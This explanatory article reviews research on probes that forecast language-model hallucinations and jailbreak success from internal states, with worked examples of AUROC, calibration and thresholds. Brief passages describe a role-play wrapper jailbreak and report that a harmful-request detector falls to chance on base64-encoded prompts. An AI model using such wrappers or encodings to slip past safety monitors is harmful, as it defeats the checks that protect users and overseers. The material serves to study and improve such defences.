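# Predicting hallucinations and successful jailbreaks from a language model's internal states, and the limits of such prediction

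## What is being predicted, from which signals, and how a forecast is scored

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, that the user never sees. Since 2022, researchers have trained simple classifiers on these numbers to forecast how an answer will turn out. If these forecasts can warn of a failure before it reaches the user, an operator could withhold the answer, check it against a source, pass the question to a stronger model or block the request.

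The work concentrates on hallucinations, in which a model presents something false or unsupported as fact, and jailbreaks, in which a specially written prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Reading internal states requires access to the model itself, so most of the experiments use open models, which anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

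### Hallucinations and jailbreaks

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system generates and presents as factual. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models were asked for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a plausible answer, but none had the right title or year. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002, but the dissertation is from 2001.

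That answer is false about the world, but a true answer can also count as a hallucination if it departs from a source the model was supposed to use. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the founding year of Google and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. This usage is close to the older sense of the word. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source, and then to summarisation, where it covered any passage that the document did not support, even a true one. *HalluLens* (2025) measures some hallucinations against the model's training data instead, so an answer that was right at training time but has since gone out of date does not count. The choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators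 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, and so affects what a classifier trained on that benchmark learns to detect. Here, an answer is a hallucination if it is false about the world or if a supplied source does not support it.

Suppose a model refuses to write a message meant to frighten a colleague. The user then asks for a scene from a stage play in which the villain reads such a message aloud. The added text is a wrapper around the same request, and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides that the model has now written the message. Harmful intent is therefore a property of the prompt, while success is an outcome that also depends on the target model, how its output is sampled, and the judge. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this distinction.

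"Susceptibility" can mean either how likely a model is to fail on a particular prompt or how often it fails across many prompts. In the same study, Luo and colleagues gave the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts to three models, and the attacks succeeded 27 times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 70 times on a Mistral model and 10 times on a Qwen model. These rates compare the models but don't identify which 27 prompts succeeded against Llama. A high rate is also not always due to the wrappers, since the Mistral model complied with 68 per cent of the harmful requests when they had no wrapper.

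Errors vary in the same way. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems in ten languages. It solved 71.6 per cent of them in English and 14.5 per cent of the same problems in Swahili. For each prompt they sampled five answers and recorded the fraction that were correct. A forecast therefore has to match a frequency, which here can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

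### Hidden states and probes

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Both add their output to the token's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

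OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. Most studies use only the hidden state for one token at one layer.

A probe is a small classifier that turns the chosen hidden state into a prediction. The usual form is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

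Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states with known outcomes and, without changing the language model, adjust w and b until p fits those outcomes as closely as possible.

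An even simpler method needs no gradual fitting. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states of questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and subtracted:

w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

The score of a new hidden state is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. If the correct cases average (3, 1) and the incorrect ones (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new hidden state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the correct side. Its second number has no effect because both groups have the same average there. The score can be any positive or negative number, so it ranks cases but does not give a probability. Both methods will also rely on shortcuts, which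 are features that happen to correlate with the label in one dataset but are not what the label means.

The approach dates from 2022 and 2023, and its early results come from models long since superseded. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) worked with in-house models at Anthropic of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true and measured the probability of the reply "True", which they called P(True). They also added an output that estimated P(IK), for "I know", which is the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. This output used the question alone and was trained on 30 sampled answers per question. The training changed the whole model, so the method went beyond a probe in the present sense. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell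 (2023) did not change the model. They trained a separate classifier, SAPLMA, a neural network with three small hidden layers, to label sentences as true or false from the model's hidden states as it processed them. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B, compared with 54 per cent when the same classifier used only sentence embeddings from BERT, a separate and older language model. The finding now looks less secure, because *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied SAPLMA to altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that a superficial resemblance accounts for much of what such classifiers detect.

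### When to read, and what else to read

A pre-generation reading uses the hidden state after the model has processed the prompt but before it generates any output. Researchers usually take this state at the last prompt token, because attention gives that position access to all the earlier tokens. A reading during generation scores tokens or claims as they appear, and a reading afterwards scores the finished answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) compares a probe placed just before the answer with one at the answer's second-last token.

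The early reading leaves the most time to act, but some errors arise only after it. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that writes that Tiztoutine "is a town in Africa located in the republic of", a natural phrase because many African countries have such names. The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no correct ending remains, and the model finishes with "Niger". Different words two steps earlier would have let it name the right country.

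After an answer has been generated, the difficulty is choosing which tokens to read. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, illustrate this with a sentence that says the capital of France is Berlin and that Berlin is on the Mississippi. A probe can read the first token of such an answer, the last one, every token separately, a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, or an average or maximum over all of them. If it reads every token separately, one flagged token is enough to flag the whole answer, which catches local errors but makes false alarms more likely in long answers.

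Researchers also use signals other than raw hidden states. Attention patterns show how much each new token draws on earlier text. Wang and colleagues found that tokens drew less on earlier text in hallucinated summaries than in faithful ones, but this measure did not separate true from false answers on HaluEval, a dataset of factual errors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features out of a large set, and researchers can test which of these features are associated with wrong answers. Other methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ, which takes more computation because the model must generate every answer.

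The model's own output probabilities are the signal that takes the least compute to obtain, but they depend on wording as well as truth. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests, OPT-6.7b gave the false sentence "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of the true sentence "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", which hardly anyone would write. However, *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared the families of signals and found that hidden states and attention did best on data like their training data but lost much of their lead on new tasks, where several measures built from probabilities or from spread held up more consistently.

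### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

The most common score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand as a count of pairs. Suppose that a probe gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2. Each hallucinated answer should score above each correct one, which makes six comparisons:

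| | Correct answer, 0.5 | Correct answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answer, 0.9 | right order | right order |
| Hallucinated answer, 0.6 | right order | right order |
| Hallucinated answer, 0.4 | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is what random scores would give, and a value below 0.5 means the order is reversed.

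Dividing all five scores by ten leaves their order and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but makes them far too low as probabilities, since they now average 0.05 while three of the five answers are hallucinated. A probe is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the cases it scores near 0.8 turn out positive. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is computed by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each. A well-calibrated probe can still be useless for ranking. If it scored every answer 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated on this dataset but could not tell any two answers apart. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 would score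 0.25. The Brier score is 0.16 for the original five scores and 0.53 after the division by ten.

A working filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags or blocks a case. With a threshold of 0.5, the original probe flags two of the three hallucinations and no correct answers. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags all three hallucinations but also one correct answer. When its scores are divided by ten, a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

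SAPLMA had a similar problem. Azaria and Mitchell also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, about half of them true. The probe on the 28th layer had an AUROC of 0.76, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classified only 64 per cent of the sentences correctly, because it scored far too many as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30 per cent of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71 per cent. Changing the threshold didn't alter how the probe ranked the sentences, but finding a better one required labelled examples of the new kind of sentence.

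Calibration can also get worse when a predictor is applied to tasks or languages it was not trained on. P(IK), trained only on trivia questions, ranked arithmetic problems better than trivia, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.86, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.19 against 0.15. Kadavath and colleagues found that its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. Paganelli and colleagues measured the effect more directly in Qwen3-4B. A probe trained on English and applied to nine other languages had an average AUROC of 0.729, not far below the 0.758 of probes trained in each language, but its calibration error was 0.125 against 0.031. Applying a single correction curve to the scores did not change the ranking and reduced the error only to 0.099, because the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Training on a mixture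 of all ten languages, with the same total number of examples, reduced the error to 0.043.

Two tests by Luo and colleagues show the difference between how well a score ranks prompts and how well it classifies them at a fixed threshold. Their score, which is computed from attention patterns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, ranked paraphrased prompts and prompts from the WildJailbreak collection almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.850. But at the original threshold, its F1 (a measure that combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged) was 0.73 on the paraphrases and 0.56 on WildJailbreak. Part of that difference comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set, which affects F1 but not AUROC. When the researchers encoded all the prompts, both harmful and harmless, in a scheme such as base64, AUROC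 fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. Changing the threshold or rescaling the score can't fix this, because the score no longer tends to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

A change in writing style can worsen a probe's ranking as well as distort the scale of its scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which uses medical questions rewritten in different styles, concludes roughly that the ranking holds and only the scale needs correcting. Its Gemma-2-2B results support this, since a probe trained on textbook wording ranked questions slightly more accurately when they were in a patient's wording. For Gemma-3-4B, however, AUROC dropped from 0.77 on textbook wording to 0.67 on questions written like notes.

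A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most of the cases it should flag. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics. The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.77, combined hidden states with other signals and also had the largest calibration error. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10 per cent of negative cases, it missed 71 per cent of positive ones, the same share as the monitor that used hidden states alone. A high AUROC may also reflect information already available from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a strong predictor built from output-side information, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

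## Forecasting wrong answers before the first word is written

If an operator could predict wrong answers from a model's internal states before the model starts writing, it could avoid generating them. To test such predictions, researchers train a probe on questions the model has already answered, then measure how well the probe ranks new questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong.

These experiments predict wrong answers, which include not only hallucinations but also slips in long calculations and programs that fail a test. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also count "I don't know" as wrong, although it asserts nothing false. Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) mention a question about Daniel Bernoulli for which the key lists only physics, so any other true answer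 counts as a hallucination. A high AUROC on such labels therefore shows that a probe predicts failure in general. The probe may be worse at predicting when a model will state a falsehood as fact, especially since some hallucinations resemble correct recall inside the model.

Since a sampled answer can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) takes as its target the total probability of all the wrong answers:

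p* = Σ p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

Here x is the prompt, a runs over the possible answers, and the last term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model would answer correctly seven times in ten, p*, the probability of a wrong answer, is 0.3. Nothing computed from the prompt alone can determine which attempts will fail, so the accuracy of any forecast is limited. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model always choose the most probable next token, so that each question had one fixed answer.

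### A direction learned from trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their probe, the direction between two average hidden states, on six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They chose the best layer for each model using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. The probe did poorly on early layers, and its performance levelled off around the middle layers.

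They then learned the direction from the remaining TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three test recall: which country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The fourth contains simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth is GSM8K, a set of multi-step school-level word problems.

For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained a text-only baseline, which uses a separate OpenAI model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers and predicts from these whether the model under study will answer correctly. This baseline has no access to that model's hidden states, so it can learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. The table gives the range of the direction's AUROC across the six models, and the range of its lead over the best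 baseline for each model.

| Test questions | AUROC of the direction | Lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, as in training | 0.734 to 0.826 | −0.112 to −0.027 |
| Country of a city | 0.732 to 0.880 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Birth year | 0.680 to 0.825 | +0.057 to +0.116 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | −0.036 to +0.105 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 to 0.858 | −0.078 to +0.348 |
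| GSM8K | 0.499 to 0.601 | −0.099 to +0.020 |

The leads come from subtracting the AUROCs that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tabulate. They give different figures in their text: 5 to 18 points (of 0.01 each) on cities, 10 to 22 on birth years, 4 to 15 on medals and 28 to 39 on arithmetic. The tabulated results don't support a gain for every model. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than the direction did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835. Using a layer chosen for arithmetic raised the direction's AUROC to 0.979, but choosing that layer requires labelled arithmetic examples.

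The text-only predictor did better on TriviaQA itself. Its linear version led by about 0.05 in five of the six models, and its decision-tree version led in all six. The direction did better than both versions on cities and birth years. This pattern would be expected if the text-only predictor had learned which trivia topics a model is weak on, since that knowledge would help little with cities.

Learning the direction also takes few labelled questions. Performance was already good with 160, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of 48,540. A usable threshold is harder to transfer between datasets. Ministral 8B's direction ranked city questions with an AUROC of 0.840, but with the threshold learned on TriviaQA it classified only 50 per cent of them correctly. When the researchers learned both the direction and the threshold from city questions, accuracy was 77 per cent.

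Some of the models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The hidden states before these replies lay at the far negative end of the direction, further out than those before ordinary wrong answers. At the other end, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct birth years were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction may measure confidence. It could equally measure how familiar the person is, and their data can't separate the two. Either way, a confident error about a famous person gets a high score, so the probe is likely to miss some of the errors that best fit the definition of a hallucination.

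On GSM8K, the direction predicted wrong answers at close to chance for every model, and adding trivia questions to the training set made no difference. The hidden states held some information about whether the model would answer correctly, because classifiers trained on GSM8K itself reached 65 to 67 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for those trained on TriviaQA. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, with cities and birth years the main exception, so a direction learned from one kind of question is often of little use for predicting errors on another. The models also solved only 11 to 44 per cent of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they answered with little or no written working.

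### Probes trained on mathematics and code

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the kind of problem they wanted to predict. They used several small Qwen models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. For most of the mathematics results, the probes predicted whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct. The probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.784 on GSM8K and 0.845 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Directions trained on trivia had reached at most 0.601 on GSM8K. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, but the results show that success on problems that require working can be predictable before the working starts.

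Lugoloobi and colleagues used one of their datasets to compare how well probes predict difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model. It contains about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score estimated from the results of large numbers of students. They trained one set of probes to predict this score and another to predict each model's own success rate. The probes predicted human difficulty better. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

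Part of that gap may come from the labels. The human score is fairly precise because it comes from student results, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rate is estimated from five attempts per problem. Human difficulty is also easier to predict from a problem's wording. A predictor that used only word counts, giving rare words more weight, reached 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty but 0.25 to 0.47 on the models' success. The hidden states therefore added more to the forecast of a model's own success, by 0.15 to 0.19, than to the forecast of human difficulty. The probes also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human scores did, which is evidence that they detect something about the model as well as the problem.

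In most comparisons the probes beat word counts clearly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the margin was 0.845 against 0.761 on MATH and 0.784 against 0.568 on GSM8K. There are exceptions:

- On programming tasks from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, word counts scored 0.83 for the model distilled from R1 and the probe scored 0.81.
- On the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder competition, word counts beat the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 0.840 to 0.765, though the model solved only three of the 30 problems.
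- For Qwen2.5-1.5B, when it gave a single answer to each mathematics problem, the length of the question alone averaged 0.73 and the probe 0.68.

These results bear on a stronger-looking finding about code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first program would pass the tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco subtracted the part of each hidden-state value predicted by prompt length and retrained the probe, AUROC fell only to 0.842. But length is a weak baseline on this benchmark. In tests of two Qwen coding models by Lugoloobi and colleagues, length stayed below 0.65, while word counts reached 0.84 to 0.86 and probes reached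 0.90 to 0.91. Di Cicco did not compare the probe with word counts, and the tasks ranged from easy to hard, so much of the signal may be task difficulty.

### When the model reasons for longer

GPT-OSS-20B has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort, which control how much working it writes before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that moving from low to high raised accuracy from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent while the AUROC of their linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read from the hidden states before the answer. The two pairs of figures measure different things, however. The accuracies are for MATH alone, and the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The results for each dataset give a more mixed picture:

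| Test set | Problems | Accuracy, low to high effort | AUROC, low to high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 to 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 to 0.680 |
| AMC (school competition) | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 to 0.691 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 to 0.375 |

On MATH, where the model's accuracy rose by more than five points, the probe's AUROC did not fall. It fell most on AIME, where the model failed on only two problems at high effort, so the probe's scores for one or two problems can decide the result. Two failures and 28 successes make 56 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.375 means that the probe ordered 21 of them correctly.

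The same two failures account for the reported recovery with a non-linear probe. A small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the information is still present but harder to access. On AIME the network scored 0.858, or 48 of the 56 pairs. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680). When the researchers instead predicted the success rate on the AMC problems, the network's correlation at high effort was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

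The fall on AMC, which has nearly 3,000 test problems, is much better evidence that extra reasoning makes failure harder to predict. But the cause may not lie in the hidden states. Predictions from word counts also became less accurate on AMC, falling from 0.692 to 0.625, so the failures that remain at high effort are harder to predict from the problem's wording too. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning fixes the predictable failures first, leaving those that depend on choices the model makes over thousands of tokens it hasn't yet written.

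Probes for reasoning models also transferred less well from one set of mathematics problems to another. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.794 on MATH, not far below the 0.846 of a probe trained on MATH. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, the probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.540 on MATH, while the one trained on MATH scored 0.850.

### Choosing a model by its predicted success

Forecasts of this quality can still save money if several models are available. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that sends each question to the model with the highest value of

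p − λc

where p is the probability of success predicted by that model's probe, c is its average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ at 0.2, a model with p = 0.95 and c = 1 scores 0.75, and a cheaper one with p = 0.85 and c = 0.1 scores 0.83, so the question goes to the cheaper model.

The router chose among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model distilled from R1, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three effort settings. On MATH, one setting of the router reached 92.1 per cent accuracy for $12.56. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort reached 92.0 per cent for $40.00, so the router saved about 70 per cent. But GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort reached 91.4 per cent for $11.78, and the router improved on that by 0.7 of a percentage point at slightly higher cost. On GSM8K, the router matched Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 94.5 per cent but cost no less than using that model for every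 problem. The benefit was clearer on AIME 2025, where the router matched the best model's 93.3 per cent for $1.13 instead of $1.74, though on only 30 problems.

### Reading before and after the answer

A reading taken after the answer contains more information, since the hidden state then reflects what the model wrote. Mrykhin and Malykh compared readings from before and after the answer in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Their probing method also inserts a few extra vectors, usually about five, into the model's input. Training adjusts these vectors together with the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged. The vectors work like an instruction written in numbers instead of words, and they alter the hidden states that the probe reads.

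When the probes were applied after the answer, the added vectors raised AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on TriviaQA and from 0.737 to 0.838 on MedQA. The smallest model was near chance on MedQA with either method. The new probe applied before the answer also beat the ordinary linear probe applied after it in eight of nine cases. This shows that an ordinary linear probe can leave a good deal of information unused, but not that the answer adds no information, because the comparison changes both the method and the position. Training the added vectors took 85 minutes on a graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for the largest model on GSM8K, whereas fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states takes minutes.

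Neither probe worked well on an unfamiliar dataset. Using Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained each probe on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. The new method scored 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on MedQA and 0.516 on GSM8K, and the linear probe scored 0.549, 0.512 and 0.568. On TriviaQA, they also used one model's hidden states to judge answers written by another. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model, but the best detector for a given model's answers was typically the one built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B. Once an answer has been written, the hidden states of a more capable model can therefore be more useful for judging it than those of the model that wrote it.

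*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be wrong from hidden states 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, before any answer appears. It studies looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. On 412 answers, 45 of them wrong, the hidden states predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did about as well as the hidden states at comparing different questions, so the weak surface baseline had overstated how much of the signal was available only inside the model.

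### Whether a probe finds the answer or computes it

A probe that predicts errors might detect that the model is about to make a mistake, or it might compute the correct answer itself from the question. Addition offers a way to test which it does, because every quantity is known. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the first digit of the result. They trained one probe to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit.

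An ordinary linear probe that treats the digit as a quantity failed at both tasks. A circular probe worked much better. It uses two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, to place the hidden state h on a flat plane, and reads the digit from the angle, as on a clock face with ten hours:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

In the last layers, this probe and two more flexible ones predicted both the model's digit and the correct digit with around 90 per cent accuracy or more. They could therefore often recover the correct digit even when the model was about to write a wrong one.

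To find out whether the probes were doing the addition, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5 of the model's 26 layers. Probes there could read the digits of the two original numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, so a probe able to add would have had everything it needed to give the correct result. But the result became readable only in much later layers, so the model must do most of the computation. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine a partial and noisy copy of the right answer rather than read a clean one. Their caution seems right, because a small network trained on 560 examples may be unable to learn addition from scratch but still able to finish a sum that the model has nearly completed.

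An error detector can compare the two predicted digits and flag a likely error when they differ. This method and several variants were right more than 90 per cent of the time on test data with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sums. In normal use, however, Gemma 2 2B gets only about 1 per cent of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect sums. In 10,000 sums with 104 errors, it would catch about 99 errors and raise about 495 false alarms, so only one warning in six would be correct.

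The detectors transferred better than the trivia direction had. Detectors trained on bare sums were right about 85 per cent of the time on addition steps within GSM8K problems, where the model wrote each step as an equation. On free-form working, the best detector, trained on sums with a wider range of numbers, was right 72 per cent of the time. A second model, Phi-3, gave similar results on bare sums and on steps written as equations. These probes target a particular quantity just before the model writes it, which may explain why they transfer. In a multi-step problem, the warning therefore comes only once the working has begun.

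Detecting a faulty step did not make it easy to correct. Sun and colleagues flagged 178 faulty steps and asked the model to redo each one, and the best wording fixed 21 of them (11.8 per cent). *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models. A probe predicted fairly well, partway through the reasoning, whether the final answer would be right. When the probe's score was low, the model was prompted to ask a question and rewrite the doubtful step, but the change was as likely to ruin correct reasoning as to fix wrong reasoning. An early warning is more useful if the operator can withhold the answer or pass the question to another model.

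### How much of the forecast is about the model

A forecast made before the answer can draw on what the question is like and what the particular model has learned. To estimate how much the question alone contributes, Seo and colleagues gave the questions to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and no access to Llama-3-8B, then trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict Llama's errors. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset, so much of a probe's performance on these benchmarks requires no knowledge of the model.

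They then made the questions harder to exploit by testing on fields absent from the training data. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions from different fields, this lowered the AUROC of a probe on Llama's hidden states from 0.888 to 0.703 and that of the encoder from 0.826 to 0.576, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On questions that call for longer explanations, the same change cut the lead from 0.15 to 0.07. Subtracting AUROCs is a rough way to separate the two kinds of information, but the result for short factual questions agrees with the lead that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on cities and birth years. For factual recall, the hidden states contain a usable signal about the particular model, but it is considerably smaller than the AUROCs alone suggest. When the model must work out the answer, that signal is weaker and depends more on training the probe on the same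 kind of problem.

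## Detecting unsupported claims as they are written

A forecast made before the first word can rate an answer as risky, but it cannot locate the error. This hardly matters for a one-line answer to a trivia question, but in a biography or a summary of a court case, true and invented details appear together, and a single score for the whole answer is of little help. Once the text exists, a probe can score each name, date or sentence separately. But if users see the text as the model produces it, they may read a false detail before the detector flags it. A method that needs the finished answer can only be used to withhold or correct it.

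### Checking the entities in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented details token by token. They worked with entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations, because an entity is a specific span of text. Earlier checking methods break an answer into claims and reword them, so the claims no longer correspond to particular tokens.

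Obeso and colleagues asked five open models questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and requested as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A real name in the wrong context counted as unsupported. The researchers also treated "Insufficient Information" as a hallucination, so a true detail that the search could not confirm got the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels may therefore partly learn to detect how obscure a detail is.

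To check the labels, a person independently verified 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84 per cent. In a second check, a language model planted 904 errors in 100 passages reworded from Wikipedia. Claude flagged 729 of the errors (80.6 per cent), but it also flagged 15.8 per cent of the entities it picked out from unaltered text. At these rates, if an answer contained 20 false entities and 80 true ones, Claude would flag about 16 of the false ones and 13 of the true ones, so more than 40 per cent of its hallucination labels would be wrong. The researchers used such labels both to train the probes and to measure how well they work.

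### From entity labels to token scores

The basic probe is linear. It reads each token's hidden state about 95 per cent of the way through the model's layers and gives a probability p that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. Every token in such an entity has the label 1, and all other tokens have the label 0. Often only part of an entity is wrong, though. In "born in 2002" the error may lie in the last two digits, and there is no reason for "born" to get a high score. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise, therefore combines a token part and an entity part:

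loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

Here y is the label, i runs over tokens and s over entities. For a predicted probability p, the binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, so it is small when p is close to the label. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities.

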